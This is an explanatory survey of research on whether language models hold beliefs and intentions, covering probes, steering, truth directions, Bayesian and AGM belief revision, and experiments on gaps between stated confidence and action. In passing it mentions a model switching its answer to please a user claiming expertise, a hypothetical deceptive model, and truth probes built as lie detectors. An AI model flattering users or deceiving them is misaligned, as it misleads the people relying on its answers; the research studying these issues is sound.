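# Beliefs and intentions in language models: how they are represented, maintained and revised, and whether architecture can make them reliable

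## What a belief or an intention would be in a language model

A language model is a neural network that continues text. Given an opening such as "New Orleans is in", it assigns a probability to every possible next word. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude produce their replies by picking a likely word, adding it to the text and repeating. People routinely describe these systems as knowing, assuming and planning things, and a growing group of philosophers and computer scientists is studying what those descriptions could refer to. In their work, a belief is a state of a model that represents a claim as true and shapes what the model writes and does. This definition leaves open whether the model is conscious. A credence is a degree of belief, expressed as a probability between 0 and 1. An intention is a choice of action or goal that a system commits to before acting and that guides its later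 steps.

### How a transformer works

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a network design from 2017. Text enters as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the network turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers that at first reflects only the token itself. A stack of layers then refines these vectors. In each layer, attention moves information from earlier tokens to later ones, and then a small neural network processes each position separately (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024, *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*). Through attention, the vector for "Orleans" can reflect that "New" came before it. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) gives the example "The student chose the class because it was easy", where attention lets the vector for "it" reflect the word's link to "class".

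The residual stream is the running vector at each position. Every layer reads from it and adds to it, and the numbers the network computes along the way are called activations. The model predicts the next token from the residual stream at the last position after the last layer, so anything relevant to that prediction has to reach that one vector. Information flows only from earlier tokens to later ones and from lower layers to higher ones, so a result computed in the top layers can get back to the lower layers only if the model outputs it as a token.

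Each layer's computation depends on the weights, the adjustable numbers that connect the parts of the network. In pretraining, developers run the model on a very large body of text and adjust the weights slightly to raise the probability it gives to the actual next token. They then train it on sample conversations and on responses that people have ranked, to make it a usable assistant. After that, the weights normally stay fixed.

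A language model can hold a belief in its weights or in its activations. A stored belief is in the weights. For example, a model can answer that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris even when the prompt doesn't contain that information. An in-context belief comes from the text the model is processing. If a story mentions that the key is in the chest, the model can continue the story accordingly, but that belief is in the activations and disappears with the text. Philosophers had already distinguished dispositional beliefs, which a person keeps even while asleep, from occurrent ones, which are active at a given moment. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, places dispositional beliefs in a network's weights and occurrent ones in its activations. The two distinctions don't quite match, because a stored belief also has to appear in the activations whenever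 the model uses it.

### Probes, interventions and steering

Anyone with a copy of a neural network can read and change every number in it, which is impossible with a brain. Researchers can also train a probe, a small classifier that predicts some property from the network's activations. In a well-known 2023 study, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a transformer called Othello-GPT only on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or describing the board. They then trained probes to predict from its activations whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty. Goldstein and Levinstein report in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026) that the probes had an error rate of 1.7%.

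Goldstein and Levinstein point out that a probe can succeed even if the model does not represent the board. The activations might only preserve the list of moves, while the probe learns the rules of Othello in its own training and works out the board from the moves. Researchers therefore need causal interventions, in which they alter chosen activations and check whether the output depends on them. For example, after the prompt "I ate these", the model should prefer "apples" to "apple" as the next word. If an experimenter edits the representation of "these" from plural to singular and "apple" becomes more likely than "apples", the model was using that representation. In a similar test on Othello-GPT, researchers flipped a square on the model's internal board, and its predicted moves changed to fit the altered position.

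Researchers use a variant called causal tracing to look for where a model draws on a stored fact. Meng and colleagues (2022), whose method Chalmers describes, scrambled a model's activations for "The Eiffel Tower" until it no longer completed the sentence with "Paris". They then put back original activations to see which ones restored the answer. As expected, activations in the last layer had the largest effect, followed by certain activations in a middle layer.

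Steering means adding a vector to a model's activations to change its behaviour. In 2024 researchers at Anthropic found a direction in the residual stream of their model Claude 3 Sonnet that became active when the input mentioned or showed the Golden Gate Bridge. When they steered the model by amplifying this direction, its responses became obsessively focused on the bridge. This is good evidence that the direction represents a concept, but a concept is not yet a belief, because it doesn't include any claim about the bridge that could be true or false.

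### Two accounts of belief

In the usual philosophical sense, to believe something is roughly to regard it as true, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. This does not require actively thinking about it. Philosophers disagree about what it takes for a system to have beliefs.

Interpretationists hold that a system has beliefs if attributing them predicts its behaviour well. In a 1981 formulation quoted in *AI Wellbeing* (2025), Daniel Dennett says that anything whose behaviour we can predict well by treating it as a rational agent "is in the fullest sense of the word a believer". It needs no particular internal machinery. On this account, we have to attribute beliefs and desires together, because an action reveals what an agent believes only if we know what it wants. A dog heading for unattended food is easy to interpret because we know that dogs want food. Language models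 are harder, according to *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025), because their goals are as uncertain as their beliefs and many combinations of the two fit the same behaviour. A model that only converses also gives us no actions to check its words against, so if it contradicts something it said earlier, it may be hard to tell which statement it believed.

That objection has less force against agents that write code, run tests and change their plans when a test fails. Goldstein and Levinstein find it natural to describe such agents as having beliefs about the codebase and intentions to fix it. They still regard the question as open, partly because the user's prompt supplies the goals.

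Representationalists, such as Jerry Fodor and Fred Dretske, hold that a belief requires an internal state that represents the claim and plays the right causal role in the system. *The Nature of Belief From a Philosophical Perspective* (Schwitzgebel, 2022) calls this probably the dominant account in recent academic philosophy, but defends a rival closer to interpretationism. On most versions of the representationalist account, the state must carry information about what it represents, and the system must use that information. Researchers can use probes to test whether a model's internal state carries the information, and interventions to test whether the model uses it.

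A representation must also be capable of being wrong. Suppose a neural state in a frog responds to flies and occasionally to bees. Unless something determines that the state represents only flies, the frog makes no mistake when it responds to a bee, because it has correctly detected a fly or a bee. Theorists usually hold that a history of selection determines what a state represents, and for a network that history is its training. Millière and Buckner describe how one could detect a misrepresentation in a language model. Suppose the model gives a singular subject a plural verb, and a probe finds that the activations encode "plural". If switching them to "singular" corrects the verb, that is evidence that the model misrepresented the subject and that this caused the mistake.

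In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that converses intelligently by looking up each reply in a giant table of all possible exchanges. Interpretationists will struggle to deny that this machine has beliefs, whereas representationalists can easily deny it. Language models are not lookup tables, since they produce text that appears nowhere in their training data, but the example shows why the two camps look for different evidence.

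Instability is a problem for both. A slight rewording of a prompt can change a model's answer, so it is unclear whether there is a single believer. Goldstein and Levinstein consider the reply that every session creates a separate agent with its own beliefs and desires. Chalmers defends a similar view in the abstract of a talk, *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, where he says that users talk to "quasi-agents" with "quasi-beliefs", each tied to the memory of a particular conversation.

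### Four standards and a log

Herrmann and Levinstein look inside the model because the usual ways of measuring belief from outside don't work on language models. Money can give a person an incentive to report their credence accurately. If they announce a credence *x* in a claim and receive 1 − (1 − *x*)² dollars if it turns out true and 1 − *x*² dollars if it turns out false, they maximise their expected winnings by announcing their real credence. A language model cannot receive the payment and may not care about it.

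We can't simply read a model's credence in an answer off its output. The probability of the token "Paris" is the probability of a particular wording, and a model whose credence in the answer is 1 may still split probability between "Paris" and "the French capital".

Herrmann and Levinstein propose four standards for counting an internal state as a belief, each of which can be met to a greater or lesser degree. Accuracy requires that the state mostly match the truth on questions where the model ought to know the answer. Researchers can check this only on settled facts, where many other properties coincide with truth, such as being easy to verify online or being what most Westerners believe. Coherence requires that the state respect logic and paraphrase. "The cup is to the right of the dog" should get the same verdict as "the dog is to the left of the cup", and a method of reading the state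 that works on two sentences should also work on their conjunction. Researchers can test coherence without knowing the truth. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but a coherent model should not accept both "even" and "odd". Coherence alone is not enough, because a state that tracks what most Westerners believe can also be coherent.

Uniformity requires that the same way of decoding the model's state work across subjects, for cities as well as for numbers. This is the most pragmatic of the four requirements. A model could track truth with a different code for each topic. Herrmann and Levinstein grant that such a model would have beliefs in some sense, but it would have no single representation that an outsider could read in a new domain.

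The use criterion requires that the model rely on the state to produce its output. In one illustration, an experimenter asks a model whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple out into the rain, and it picks the umbrella. The experimenter then shifts the model's internal state for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false. If the model now picks the newspaper, it was using the belief. Real cases are harder to judge because a belief's effect depends on the model's goal. An honest model and a deceptive one both do better with true beliefs, but they will write very different things.

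Chalmers more ambitiously wants a "thought logging" system that lists an AI system's propositional attitudes as they change. Propositional attitudes are attitudes towards a claim that can be true or false, and they include beliefs, desires, credences and intentions. His sample log, for a chess program, contains the goal of winning, a judgement with credence 0.8 that moving the queen to f8 will win, the goal of making that move, and the move. A list of active concepts would not be enough, because if "kill" and "humans" are both active, the model might be representing an instruction to kill humans or an instruction not to. Even a list of complete claims would not show whether each one was a goal, a belief or a supposition.

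A complete log of a model's attitudes is probably impossible, because anyone who believes *p* arguably also believes "*p* or *q*" for every *q*. Chalmers therefore suggests recording only active or important attitudes, though he concedes that no existing method comes close to doing this. Standard probes need separate training for each claim, and a model's written reasoning, though already in sentences, is often wrong about what produced the answer. To avoid the argument over whether machines have minds, Chalmers is willing to count "generalized" attitudes, a category broad enough to include a thermostat's representation of the temperature.

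### Intention

*Intention is choice with commitment* (Cohen and Levesque, 1990) is the standard formal treatment of intention. It builds on the work of the philosopher Michael Bratman, who understood intentions as partial plans that an agent is committed to carrying out. This commitment separates intentions from predictions and wishes. I can predict that I will oversleep without intending to, and I can wish I played the cello without ever trying to learn. Someone who intends to catch the 8:15 train has to work out how to get to the station, turns down a phone call at eight, and looks for a taxi if the bus doesn't come.

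An agent that commits to a goal needs a rule for when to drop it. In Cohen and Levesque's theory, as *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture* (Rao and Georgeff, 1991) describes it, a "fanatically committed" agent keeps a goal until it believes that it has achieved the goal or that the goal is unachievable. (BDI stands for belief-desire-intention, a family of software agents that grew out of this work.) Errors in an agent's beliefs can therefore cause errors in its intentions. For example, a coding agent that wrongly believes the tests have passed will stop too early.

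A language model's probabilities for the next word are predictions about text, not commitments. A state in the model would be evidence of an intention if it formed before the relevant words or actions, shaped the steps leading up to them, and persisted despite distractions.

### Two standards for changing one's mind

Herrmann and Levinstein's standards apply to a model at a single moment, but the philosopher Grace Helton argues that believing something requires the ability to revise it. On her view, you believe something only if you ought to give it up in the face of strong counter-evidence, and you ought to do only what you can do. Fixed weights seem to prevent a model from meeting this requirement. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that a model learns from its prompt, so at least its in-context beliefs can change.

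For credences the classical standard is Bayes' rule. After learning evidence *E*, the new credence in a hypothesis *H* should equal the old credence in *H* given *E*:

P(*H* | *E*) = P(*E* | *H*) P(*H*) / [P(*E* | *H*) P(*H*) + P(*E* | not-*H*) P(not-*H*)]

Suppose you are 80% confident that a museum is open, then arrive to find the windows dark. Dark windows have a probability of 0.1 if the museum is open and 0.7 if it is closed, so your new credence should be 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.14), or about 0.36. Then a visitor walks in through the front door, which has a probability of 0.5 if the museum is open and 0.05 if it is closed, whatever the state of the windows. Your credence should rise to about 0.85. It should also end at 0.85 if you see the visitor first and the windows second, so experimenters can change the order of the evidence and check whether the answer changes. How binding the rule is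 remains disputed even for humans, and Herrmann and Levinstein note that philosophers agree much more about consistency at one time than about consistency over time.

The classical standard for beliefs that are either held or not held, without degrees, is the AGM theory, named after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, who published it in 1985. *From Doyle to AGM* (Almeida and Casals, 2026) introduces the problem with an example. You believe that John was born in Portugal, that Pedro was born in Massaguassú, and that the two are compatriots, so you infer that Massaguassú is in Portugal. Then you learn that it is in Brazil. Accepting this calls for *revision*, which means adding the new belief and removing enough old ones to restore consistency. Logic alone does not determine whether to give up John's birthplace, Pedro's, or the claim that they are compatriots. Choosing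 requires a ranking of which beliefs to protect, and the theory offers little guidance on where that ranking comes from.

*Contraction* means giving up a belief without adopting its opposite. Suppose you learn only that whoever told you the two men were compatriots was guessing. You should stop believing that they are compatriots, but you have no reason to believe that they are not. You should also stop believing that Massaguassú is in Portugal, since you had no other grounds for it. This could go wrong in a language model, because a retraction only adds a sentence to the prompt and the retracted claim is still there above it.

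### The two disputes

People who accept all these definitions still disagree about whether language models have beliefs and what would make those beliefs reliable. Some researchers think models already have beliefs, because of how they behave, what they represent internally, or both. Others think the truth signals found so far inside models are too fragile and too dependent on wording to count as stable beliefs. On reliability, some expect larger and better-trained transformers to be enough. Others want recurrence, in which a network feeds its earlier internal state into the next step and so carries forward a compact summary of the past. A third group would keep beliefs and intentions in an explicit record outside the network, where people and programs can read and correct them.

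## The case that language models already have beliefs

The simplest argument for this view applies interpretationism to language models. The philosophers Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman do this in work quoted in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026). People who work with these models already predict their behavior by attributing beliefs and desires to them. If a coding agent has just read that a test failed because a file was missing, we expect it to look for the file or create a new one. According to interpretationism, if such predictions keep succeeding, that is enough for the agent to count as believing the file is missing.

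In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald (2024) consider the idea that language models are like printing presses, which pass on text whose meaning comes from people. This idea has trouble explaining cases where a model uses a new name to refer to a new thing, which are easy to explain if models have beliefs, desires and intentions. The claim that models have these attitudes is weaker than it may sound. Lederman and Mahowald stress that interpretationism allows very simple creatures to have them, and that it doesn't require consciousness, sentience or intelligence.

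Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever go much further. Their "Whole Hog Thesis", quoted in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026), is that ChatGPT is "a full-blown linguistic and cognitive agent", on a par with humans, which can know, believe, want and wonder. According to Goldstein and Levinstein, Cappelen and Dever argue directly from the fact that models can answer questions and make suggestions, without starting from a theory of belief.

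Functionalists, who define a mental state by its causal role, can reach a similar conclusion. In the version associated with David Lewis, the role comes from common-sense truths about belief, such as that people do what they think will get them what they want. *AI Wellbeing* argues that agents built on language models fit this account almost by design, because they store sentences meant to work as beliefs and plans. Functionalists who take the role from scientific psychology may disagree, because these agents' internal machinery is so unlike ours.

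### Grounding, parrots and memorisation

Goldstein and Levinstein are more cautious than Cappelen and Dever. They think models clearly represent the world, but leave open whether models act consistently enough to have beliefs. Much of their work consists of answering objections to the first claim.

One objection is that a model trained only on text has never encountered a cat, so none of its states can be about cats. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that cats do affect the model, though indirectly, because they cause people to write about cats and this writing shapes the model. Nor is a direct causal link necessary. A barometer reading represents a coming storm even though the storm doesn't cause the reading; a drop in air pressure causes both. They also suggest that a capable model could form hypotheses about whatever produced its text, as scientists do about things too small to see, though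 they admit there is little direct evidence of this. The objection also doesn't cover the many models that now take images as input.

Representing the world may be a good way to predict words. A model that has to continue a physics textbook, for example, will do better if it has some grasp of physics. This is a reply to the "stochastic parrots" objection that training rewards a model only for predicting the next word, never for representing anything.

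Goldstein and Levinstein cite Othello-GPT, a transformer trained on lists of Othello moves, in response to the objection that models just memorise answers and apply shallow rules of thumb. Every game of Othello opens with one of four moves. The experimenters removed all games that began with one particular move from the training data, and the model still played equally well in games that began with it.

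Goldstein and Levinstein consider unstable outputs the most serious threat to the view that language models have beliefs. They call for more research on this instability, and Smolin and Wilder have since measured it.

### One hidden number behind sixteen answers

Smolin, an economist, and Wilder, a computer scientist, gave nine language models 500 cases in each of three domains. In the first, the model read a patient's profile and judged whether the patient had chronic kidney disease. In the second, it read part of a transcript of Werewolf, a game in which players try to work out which of them is secretly a werewolf, and judged whether one player was a werewolf. In the third, it read two versions of a social-science survey and forecast which would produce the higher average response.

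For each case, they asked for 16 outputs. Three were assessments of likelihood: a numerical probability, a rating from "very unlikely" to "very likely", and a choice among five probability ranges. The other 13 were yes-or-no decisions. One was a plain decision, such as whether to screen the patient, and the remaining 12 presented four decision thresholds in three different ways.

One patient was a 70-year-old man with a body mass index of 24.4 and no reported diabetes, hypertension or cardiovascular disease. Let *p* be the model's credence that he has kidney disease. One prompt told the model to screen him if the probability was at least 33.3%. Another offered a bet that gains 2 points if he has the disease and loses 1 point if he doesn't. The expected gain is 2*p* − (1 − *p*), which is positive when *p* is above 1/3. A third prompt stated that missing a real case costs twice as much as screening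 a healthy patient. The expected cost is then 2*p* without screening and 1 − *p* with it, so screening is again better when *p* is above 1/3. A model that maximises expected value should therefore give the same answer to all three prompts. In general, a bet or cost ratio of *r* to 1 corresponds to a threshold of 1/(*r* + 1). Smolin and Wilder used ratios of 2, 4, 9 and 19.

They then tried to explain all 16 outputs with a single hidden number *z* between 0 and 1 for each case, which they interpret as the model's degree of belief. For a yes-or-no decision *j*, the formula is

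logit Pr(*yes* on *j* | *z*) = α*ⱼ* + β*ⱼ* logit(*z*), where logit(*x*) = ln[*x* / (1 − *x*)]

The two constants describe how the model responds to that prompt and are the same for every case in a domain. Together they set the threshold, the value of *z* at which "yes" and "no" are equally likely. β*ⱼ* alone sets how sharply the model switches from one to the other. For the numerical probability, the formula assumes that the model's reports scatter around *z* itself.

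Suppose *z* is 0.25 for this patient, β is 4, and the model applies the stated thresholds exactly. The formula gives a 16% chance that the model screens him under the 33.3% rule and a 76% chance under the 20% rule. With a β of 1, the chances would be 40% and 57%, so the belief would be hard to detect from the decisions.

A single number could encode almost any behaviour if the formula were flexible enough, so Smolin and Wilder require that "yes" always become more likely as *z* rises. In *Do LLMs have beliefs?*, Wilder explains that a system can be perfectly predictable without having beliefs. For it to have them, the prediction must work through something that relates to the system's actions as a rational agent's beliefs would.

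### How well the number predicts

To test the formula, Smolin and Wilder estimated *z* for new cases from the three likelihood assessments and used it to predict the 13 decisions. They also estimated *z* from the decisions and used it to predict the assessments. They measured success partly by concordance, the share of pairs of cases that the predictions put in the right order. Guessing would score 0.5, and capable models scored about 0.8 to 0.95. For capable models, *z* explained 60% to 90% of the variation in outputs (R²). The formula fitted small models much less well. Adding a second hidden number or allowing more flexible curves did not detectably improve the fit.

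Smolin and Wilder also fitted the formula to two of the three ways of presenting a decision, or to two of the three domains, and used it to predict the most capable models' decisions in the third. The R² was roughly 0.6 to 0.8. This is probably the strongest part of their case, because a pattern peculiar to kidney patients or to bets wouldn't carry over.

In the best models, the stated probability alone had over 90% of the predictive power of the full estimate based on all 16 answers. It was much less predictive in weaker models.

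Weaker models also showed framing effects. They often needed a higher *z* to accept a bet than to make an equivalent decision worded differently, which could be a form of risk aversion. These effects largely disappeared in GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest model examined for them. Smolin and Wilder argue that even the weaker models can have degrees of belief, because their decisions still vary systematically with *z*. These models lack a consistent way of turning the belief into numbers and decisions.

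### Which entity has the belief

Even if *z* is a belief, it is not obvious what holds it. The candidates Wilder lists are the bare model, the model with a particular set of instructions, and the model with an entire conversation. Another possibility is a persona the model adopts. If two personas contradict each other, they might be two believers with separate views or one incoherent believer.

Smolin and Wilder made part of this question measurable by branching conversations. They took 30 cases per domain and had two models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, reason about each case five separate times without asking for a number. The five lines of reasoning differed because the models pick words partly at random. The experimenters then branched the conversation five times from the end of each line of reasoning and asked for a probability in each branch.

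The line of reasoning before a question accounted for about half of the variance in the probabilities a model gave for the same case, and the rest was variation between answers that followed identical reasoning. If beliefs belonged only to the model, the line of reasoning shouldn't matter. The experimenters also estimated *z* from answers given after one line of reasoning and used it to predict answers given after another. These predictions were usually better than chance, but generally less accurate than when both sets of answers followed the same reasoning.

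Beliefs seem to belong partly to the model and partly to the conversation. If two doctors submit the same patient's case to the same model, the shared weights and case give both conversations a similar starting point, but the model forms its view separately in each, so the doctors may be dealing with different beliefs. Anyone who wants to know what a model believed when it acted should ask in the conversation where it acted, because the model may reach a different conclusion in a new one.

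### When stated confidence and action come apart

Several groups have found that models don't act on the confidence they report. Arka Pal and colleagues (2025) tested whether models bet on events in line with their stated beliefs, and concluded that models' actions often don't match their confidence. *Confident at the moment of action* (2026) describes similar contradictions when models decide whether to use a tool and when they respond to a user who challenges them. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026), models' stated confidence stayed stable as the penalties for errors rose, as it should, but the models earned less than they would have by acting on it.

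Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) devised a stricter test in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*. If a stated probability includes all of the model's information about a diagnosis, then also learning the model's decision shouldn't help anyone predict whether the patient is ill. They tested four model configurations on four medical tasks, and in all 16 combinations the decisions revealed information that the stated probabilities left out.

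But the failures were mostly small. Adding the decision reduced the error in predicting the diagnosis by an average of 5% to 6% for DeepSeek R1 and two settings of GPT-5, and by 15% for the weaker Llama 4 Scout. Decisions also tended to move in the right direction as the stated probability rose, with a clear violation in only one of the 16 combinations. Yamin and colleagues asked for the probability and the decision in separate conversations, and the branching experiment suggests that a model may have reached slightly different beliefs in each, which would partly explain the failures.

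That explanation doesn't cover every case. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, had the model gpt-oss-20b navigate a small grid with walls, a key and a locked door. In three of the failures they describe, it correctly reported that a direction was blocked and moved that way anyway. They also estimated how much value the model lost by not taking the best action given its own beliefs, which they read from its activations. The average loss was 0.467 when they forced it to act at once and 0.268 after it had reasoned. These figures are rough because they depend on an estimate of gpt-oss-20b's goals, which predicted only 29% of new moves before reasoning and 45% after, with four moves to choose from. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) reports a similar gap between belief and action in strategic games, even for beliefs the model had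 already stated.

A person can believe that smoking is dangerous and still smoke, so a gap between belief and action doesn't prove the belief is absent. But interpretationism can't allow many such gaps, because it holds that attributing beliefs is justified only if doing so predicts behaviour. The evidence so far suggests the gaps are small for strong models making simple decisions, and larger for weaker models and in games that take many moves.

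*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) found that a model's stated confidence was a better predictor of whether it would later commit to its answer or abstain than of whether the answer was right. Such confidence guides action, as a belief should, but it may reflect the model's readiness to answer more than the facts.

### Accepting the predictions and denying the belief

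Smolin and Wilder tested only single decisions about questions with two possible answers. They acknowledge that this is a very limited part of what people use language models for. A coding agent has to keep track of hundreds of related facts for hours, and a good fit on one-off decisions doesn't establish that its beliefs would stay consistent that long.

They also concede that a sceptic could accept all their results and still deny that models have beliefs. A hospital's kidney-risk calculator could pass much of their test if someone attached the right decision rules to it, and few people would say it believes anything about its patients. An interpretationist can reply that the calculator handles only one question, whereas the same language model also makes judgements about werewolves and surveys, and nobody wrote its decision rules. On this view, belief is a matter of degree, which interpretationists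 can accept more easily than their opponents.

Some philosophers think that no behaviour of this kind could be enough. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that words have literal meaning only if they are produced with certain kinds of intention, and that language models cannot plausibly have those intentions. If they are right, a model that writes "0.25" has not stated a probability, however well the number predicts its decisions.

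Representationalists will want evidence from inside the model. In *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*, Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026) gave models false claims, such as that the capital of France is New York, and then asked for the capital. While a model reasoned, they copied its internal states into a separate run with a neutral prompt and checked whether the resulting text mentioned Paris or New York. They scored each answer from 0 to 1 by how often it appeared. In Gemma 3 27B, the true answer typically led by 0.45 when there was no false claim. The false answer led by 0.22 when the claim came from an anonymous Reddit post, and by 0.40 when it came from Encyclopedia Britannica. When the model was told only that New York is a city, the true answer led by 0.34.

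The internal states also affected the outcome. By amplifying the representation of one answer, the researchers could steer the model to that answer in 66.7% to 85.4% of cases. Representationalists ask for this kind of causal evidence, but Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues use "belief" for any concept that guides the response, whether or not the model treats it as true. A model could strongly represent New York whether it accepts the false claim or only answers as if it were true.

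## The case that truth signals inside a model are not stable beliefs

Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues could read from a model's activations which city it represented as the capital of France, but not whether it took that answer to be true. A representationalist needs a signal for truth. Researchers have used truth probes to look for one since about 2022, and much of the case against stable beliefs comes from how these probes fail.

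### How a truth probe works

To build a truth probe, researchers collect statements whose truth is not in dispute, such as "Tripoli is a city in Libya" (true) and "Rome is the name of a country" (false). They run each statement through the model and save the residual stream at its last word, at one chosen layer. Only the last word's vector can reflect the whole sentence. They then train a classifier to predict the labels from these vectors, without access to the text. A linear probe computes

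*p*(true) = σ(*θ* · *h* + *b*)

Here *h* is the saved vector, *θ* is a direction in the same space, *b* is a constant, and σ converts the result to a number between 0 and 1. If the probe also works on new statements, researchers call *θ* a truth direction.

Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell published an influential early version in 2023, using a small neural network instead of a linear probe. They trained it on five of the six subjects in a set of 6,084 statements and tested it on the sixth. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024) reports an accuracy of 71%, compared with 53% for asking the language model directly after showing it five examples.

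Before proposing their four standards for belief, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) rebuilt these probes on LLaMA 30b in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*. Accuracy ranged from 69% to 97%, depending on the subject and layer. They then tested the probes on negated sentences, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". Probes trained only on the affirmative datasets got 37% to 41% of negated scientific facts right, which is worse than guessing. Accuracy rose only to between 53% and 60% when the training data also included the affirmative versions of these facts and 550 negated statements about companies. The probes had probably learned something that correlates with truth in affirmative sentences, such as whether words like "earth", "orbit" and "sun" belong together, which doesn't change when the sentence is negated.

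### Coherence without truth

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to do without labels, because people make mistakes and may be unable to judge the output of a very capable model. Their method, contrast-consistent search, completes each question once with "Yes" and once with "No". The probe gives the two versions probabilities *p*⁺ and *p*⁻ of being true, and training minimises the sum of two penalties:

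*L*(consistency) = [*p*⁺ − (1 − *p*⁻)]²

*L*(confidence) = min(*p*⁺, *p*⁻)²

The first penalty is zero when the probabilities add up to 1. A probe could achieve that by always outputting 0.5, which the second penalty discourages. Outputs of 0.6 and 0.4 give a total penalty of 0.16, while 0.99 and 0.01 give only 0.0001. Training therefore pushes the outputs to extremes, and Levinstein and Herrmann point out that they can't be the model's credences.

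The probes averaged 71.2% accuracy, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers. Burns and colleagues also tried starting each prompt with a series of wrongly answered questions. The accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the probe's rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. The model seemed to retain its knowledge even as its answers got worse.

But when Levinstein and Herrmann applied the method to plain sentences and their negations in LLaMA 30b, the probes had very low penalties but were only 50% to 57% accurate. At the last layer, the average output was 0.97 for affirmative sentences and 0.04 for negated ones, so the probe was detecting the word "not". Burns and colleagues subtract the average vector of each group to prevent this, but it didn't work here.

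Better normalisation might fix that particular failure, but Levinstein and Herrmann also have an objection in principle. Let *x* be any statement and *C* the claim that *x* is commonly believed. Then

Pr(*x* and *C*) + Pr(not-*x* or not-*C*) = 1

because the second expression is just the negation of the first. A probe that tracks "true and commonly believed" is therefore as consistent as one that tracks truth. The same goes for any number of other properties, and requiring the probe to obey all the laws of probability would rule out only some of them.

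A probe can also be accurate without detecting what the model believes. Suppose your uncle is always wrong about whether a stock will rise, so you forecast accurately by reversing whatever he tells you. Your forecasts depend entirely on what he says, but he doesn't believe them and will keep buying the wrong stocks. A probe could likewise extract accurate answers that the model doesn't believe or act on, which is why their later standards also require that the model use the representation.

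### Probes that move the answer

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, answered part of this criticism. They paired simple statements with their opposites, so that a probe couldn't succeed by detecting a "not". They also tested whether their probes were only detecting probable text. Of the countries that could follow "The city of Paris is not in", LLaMA-2-70B assigns the highest probability to France, which makes the sentence false. Probes trained to separate probable from improbable text did worse than chance on datasets of sentences like this one. By contrast, probes trained only on comparisons of numbers classified statements about the meanings of Spanish words with over 95% accuracy in the two larger models.

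The direction of their preferred probe is the average vector of the true statements minus the average vector of the false ones. To test whether the model used this direction, they added it to the model's representation of a false statement and asked the model to label the statement. On their scale, 0 means no effect and 1 means that the model called the false statement true as confidently as it did true statements. A direction taken from sentences about cities scored 0.85 on statements about Spanish vocabulary in the 13-billion-parameter model and 0.81 in the 70-billion-parameter one. Subtracting it from true statements scored 0.97 and 0.95.

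This is good evidence that the models used the direction, at least when labelling sentences. Marks and Tegmark concede that, because their statements were uncontroversial, they can't tell whether the direction represents "true", "commonly believed" or "verifiable".

In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) give a plausible explanation of why a word predictor would have a truth direction. They trained a one-layer transformer on text in which true statements tended to appear together, as did false ones. The model first memorised individual facts and later learned to separate true statements from false ones, which improved its predictions of what came next. If truth directions arise this way in large models, they partly reflect the kind of text being processed, and we should expect them to be sensitive to context.

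How well a truth direction generalizes depends on the layer and on the data used to find it. In early layers, "true" points in opposite directions for affirmative and negated sentences. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) found that a direction that works for both becomes dominant only in the middle layers. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained probes on five kinds of truth in Llama 3.3 70B, including logical, ethical and fictional truth. The probes transferred well among the five, but were close to chance at detecting when the model had switched its answer to please a user who claimed to be an expert. Training on all the datasets together produced a single direction that worked on all of them.

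But steering along that general direction made the model slightly less confident in correct answers, while steering along the narrower directions worked as intended. So the direction that best met Herrmann and Levinstein's uniformity standard did badly on their use standard.

### Truth directions that flip during a conversation

Most of these experiments tested isolated sentences, but chatbots write in the middle of long exchanges. In *Truth-value judgment in language models*, Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024) placed related sentences before the one they were testing. Probe outputs generally changed when the earlier sentences were relevant to the claim, as they should, but they often changed when the earlier sentences were irrelevant too.

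Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, tracked truth directions through whole conversations, mostly in Google's Gemma 3 27B. They wrote yes-or-no questions and balanced each set between the two answers, so that a probe couldn't score well by detecting "yes". Generic questions covered basic science ("Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?") and the model's identity. Other questions were about the topic of a particular conversation, such as "Do you experience qualia?" (subjective experiences). The researchers gave the model each question with each answer, as if it had replied that way, and recorded its activations at the word "Yes" or "No". They then trained a linear probe on the generic questions to separate factual from non-factual answers.

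They summarise the probe's performance on a set of questions with a margin score:

margin = Σ [φ(*q*, *a*⁺) − φ(*q*, *a*⁻)]

Here φ is the probe's raw score, *a*⁺ is the factual answer to question *q*, and *a*⁻ is the other answer. Suppose that for the question about sound, the factual answer "No" scores 3 and "Yes" scores −2, so the question adds 5 to the margin. If "No" later drops to −1 and "Yes" rises to 2, the question contributes −3. A negative margin means that the wrong answers now score as more factual overall than the correct ones.

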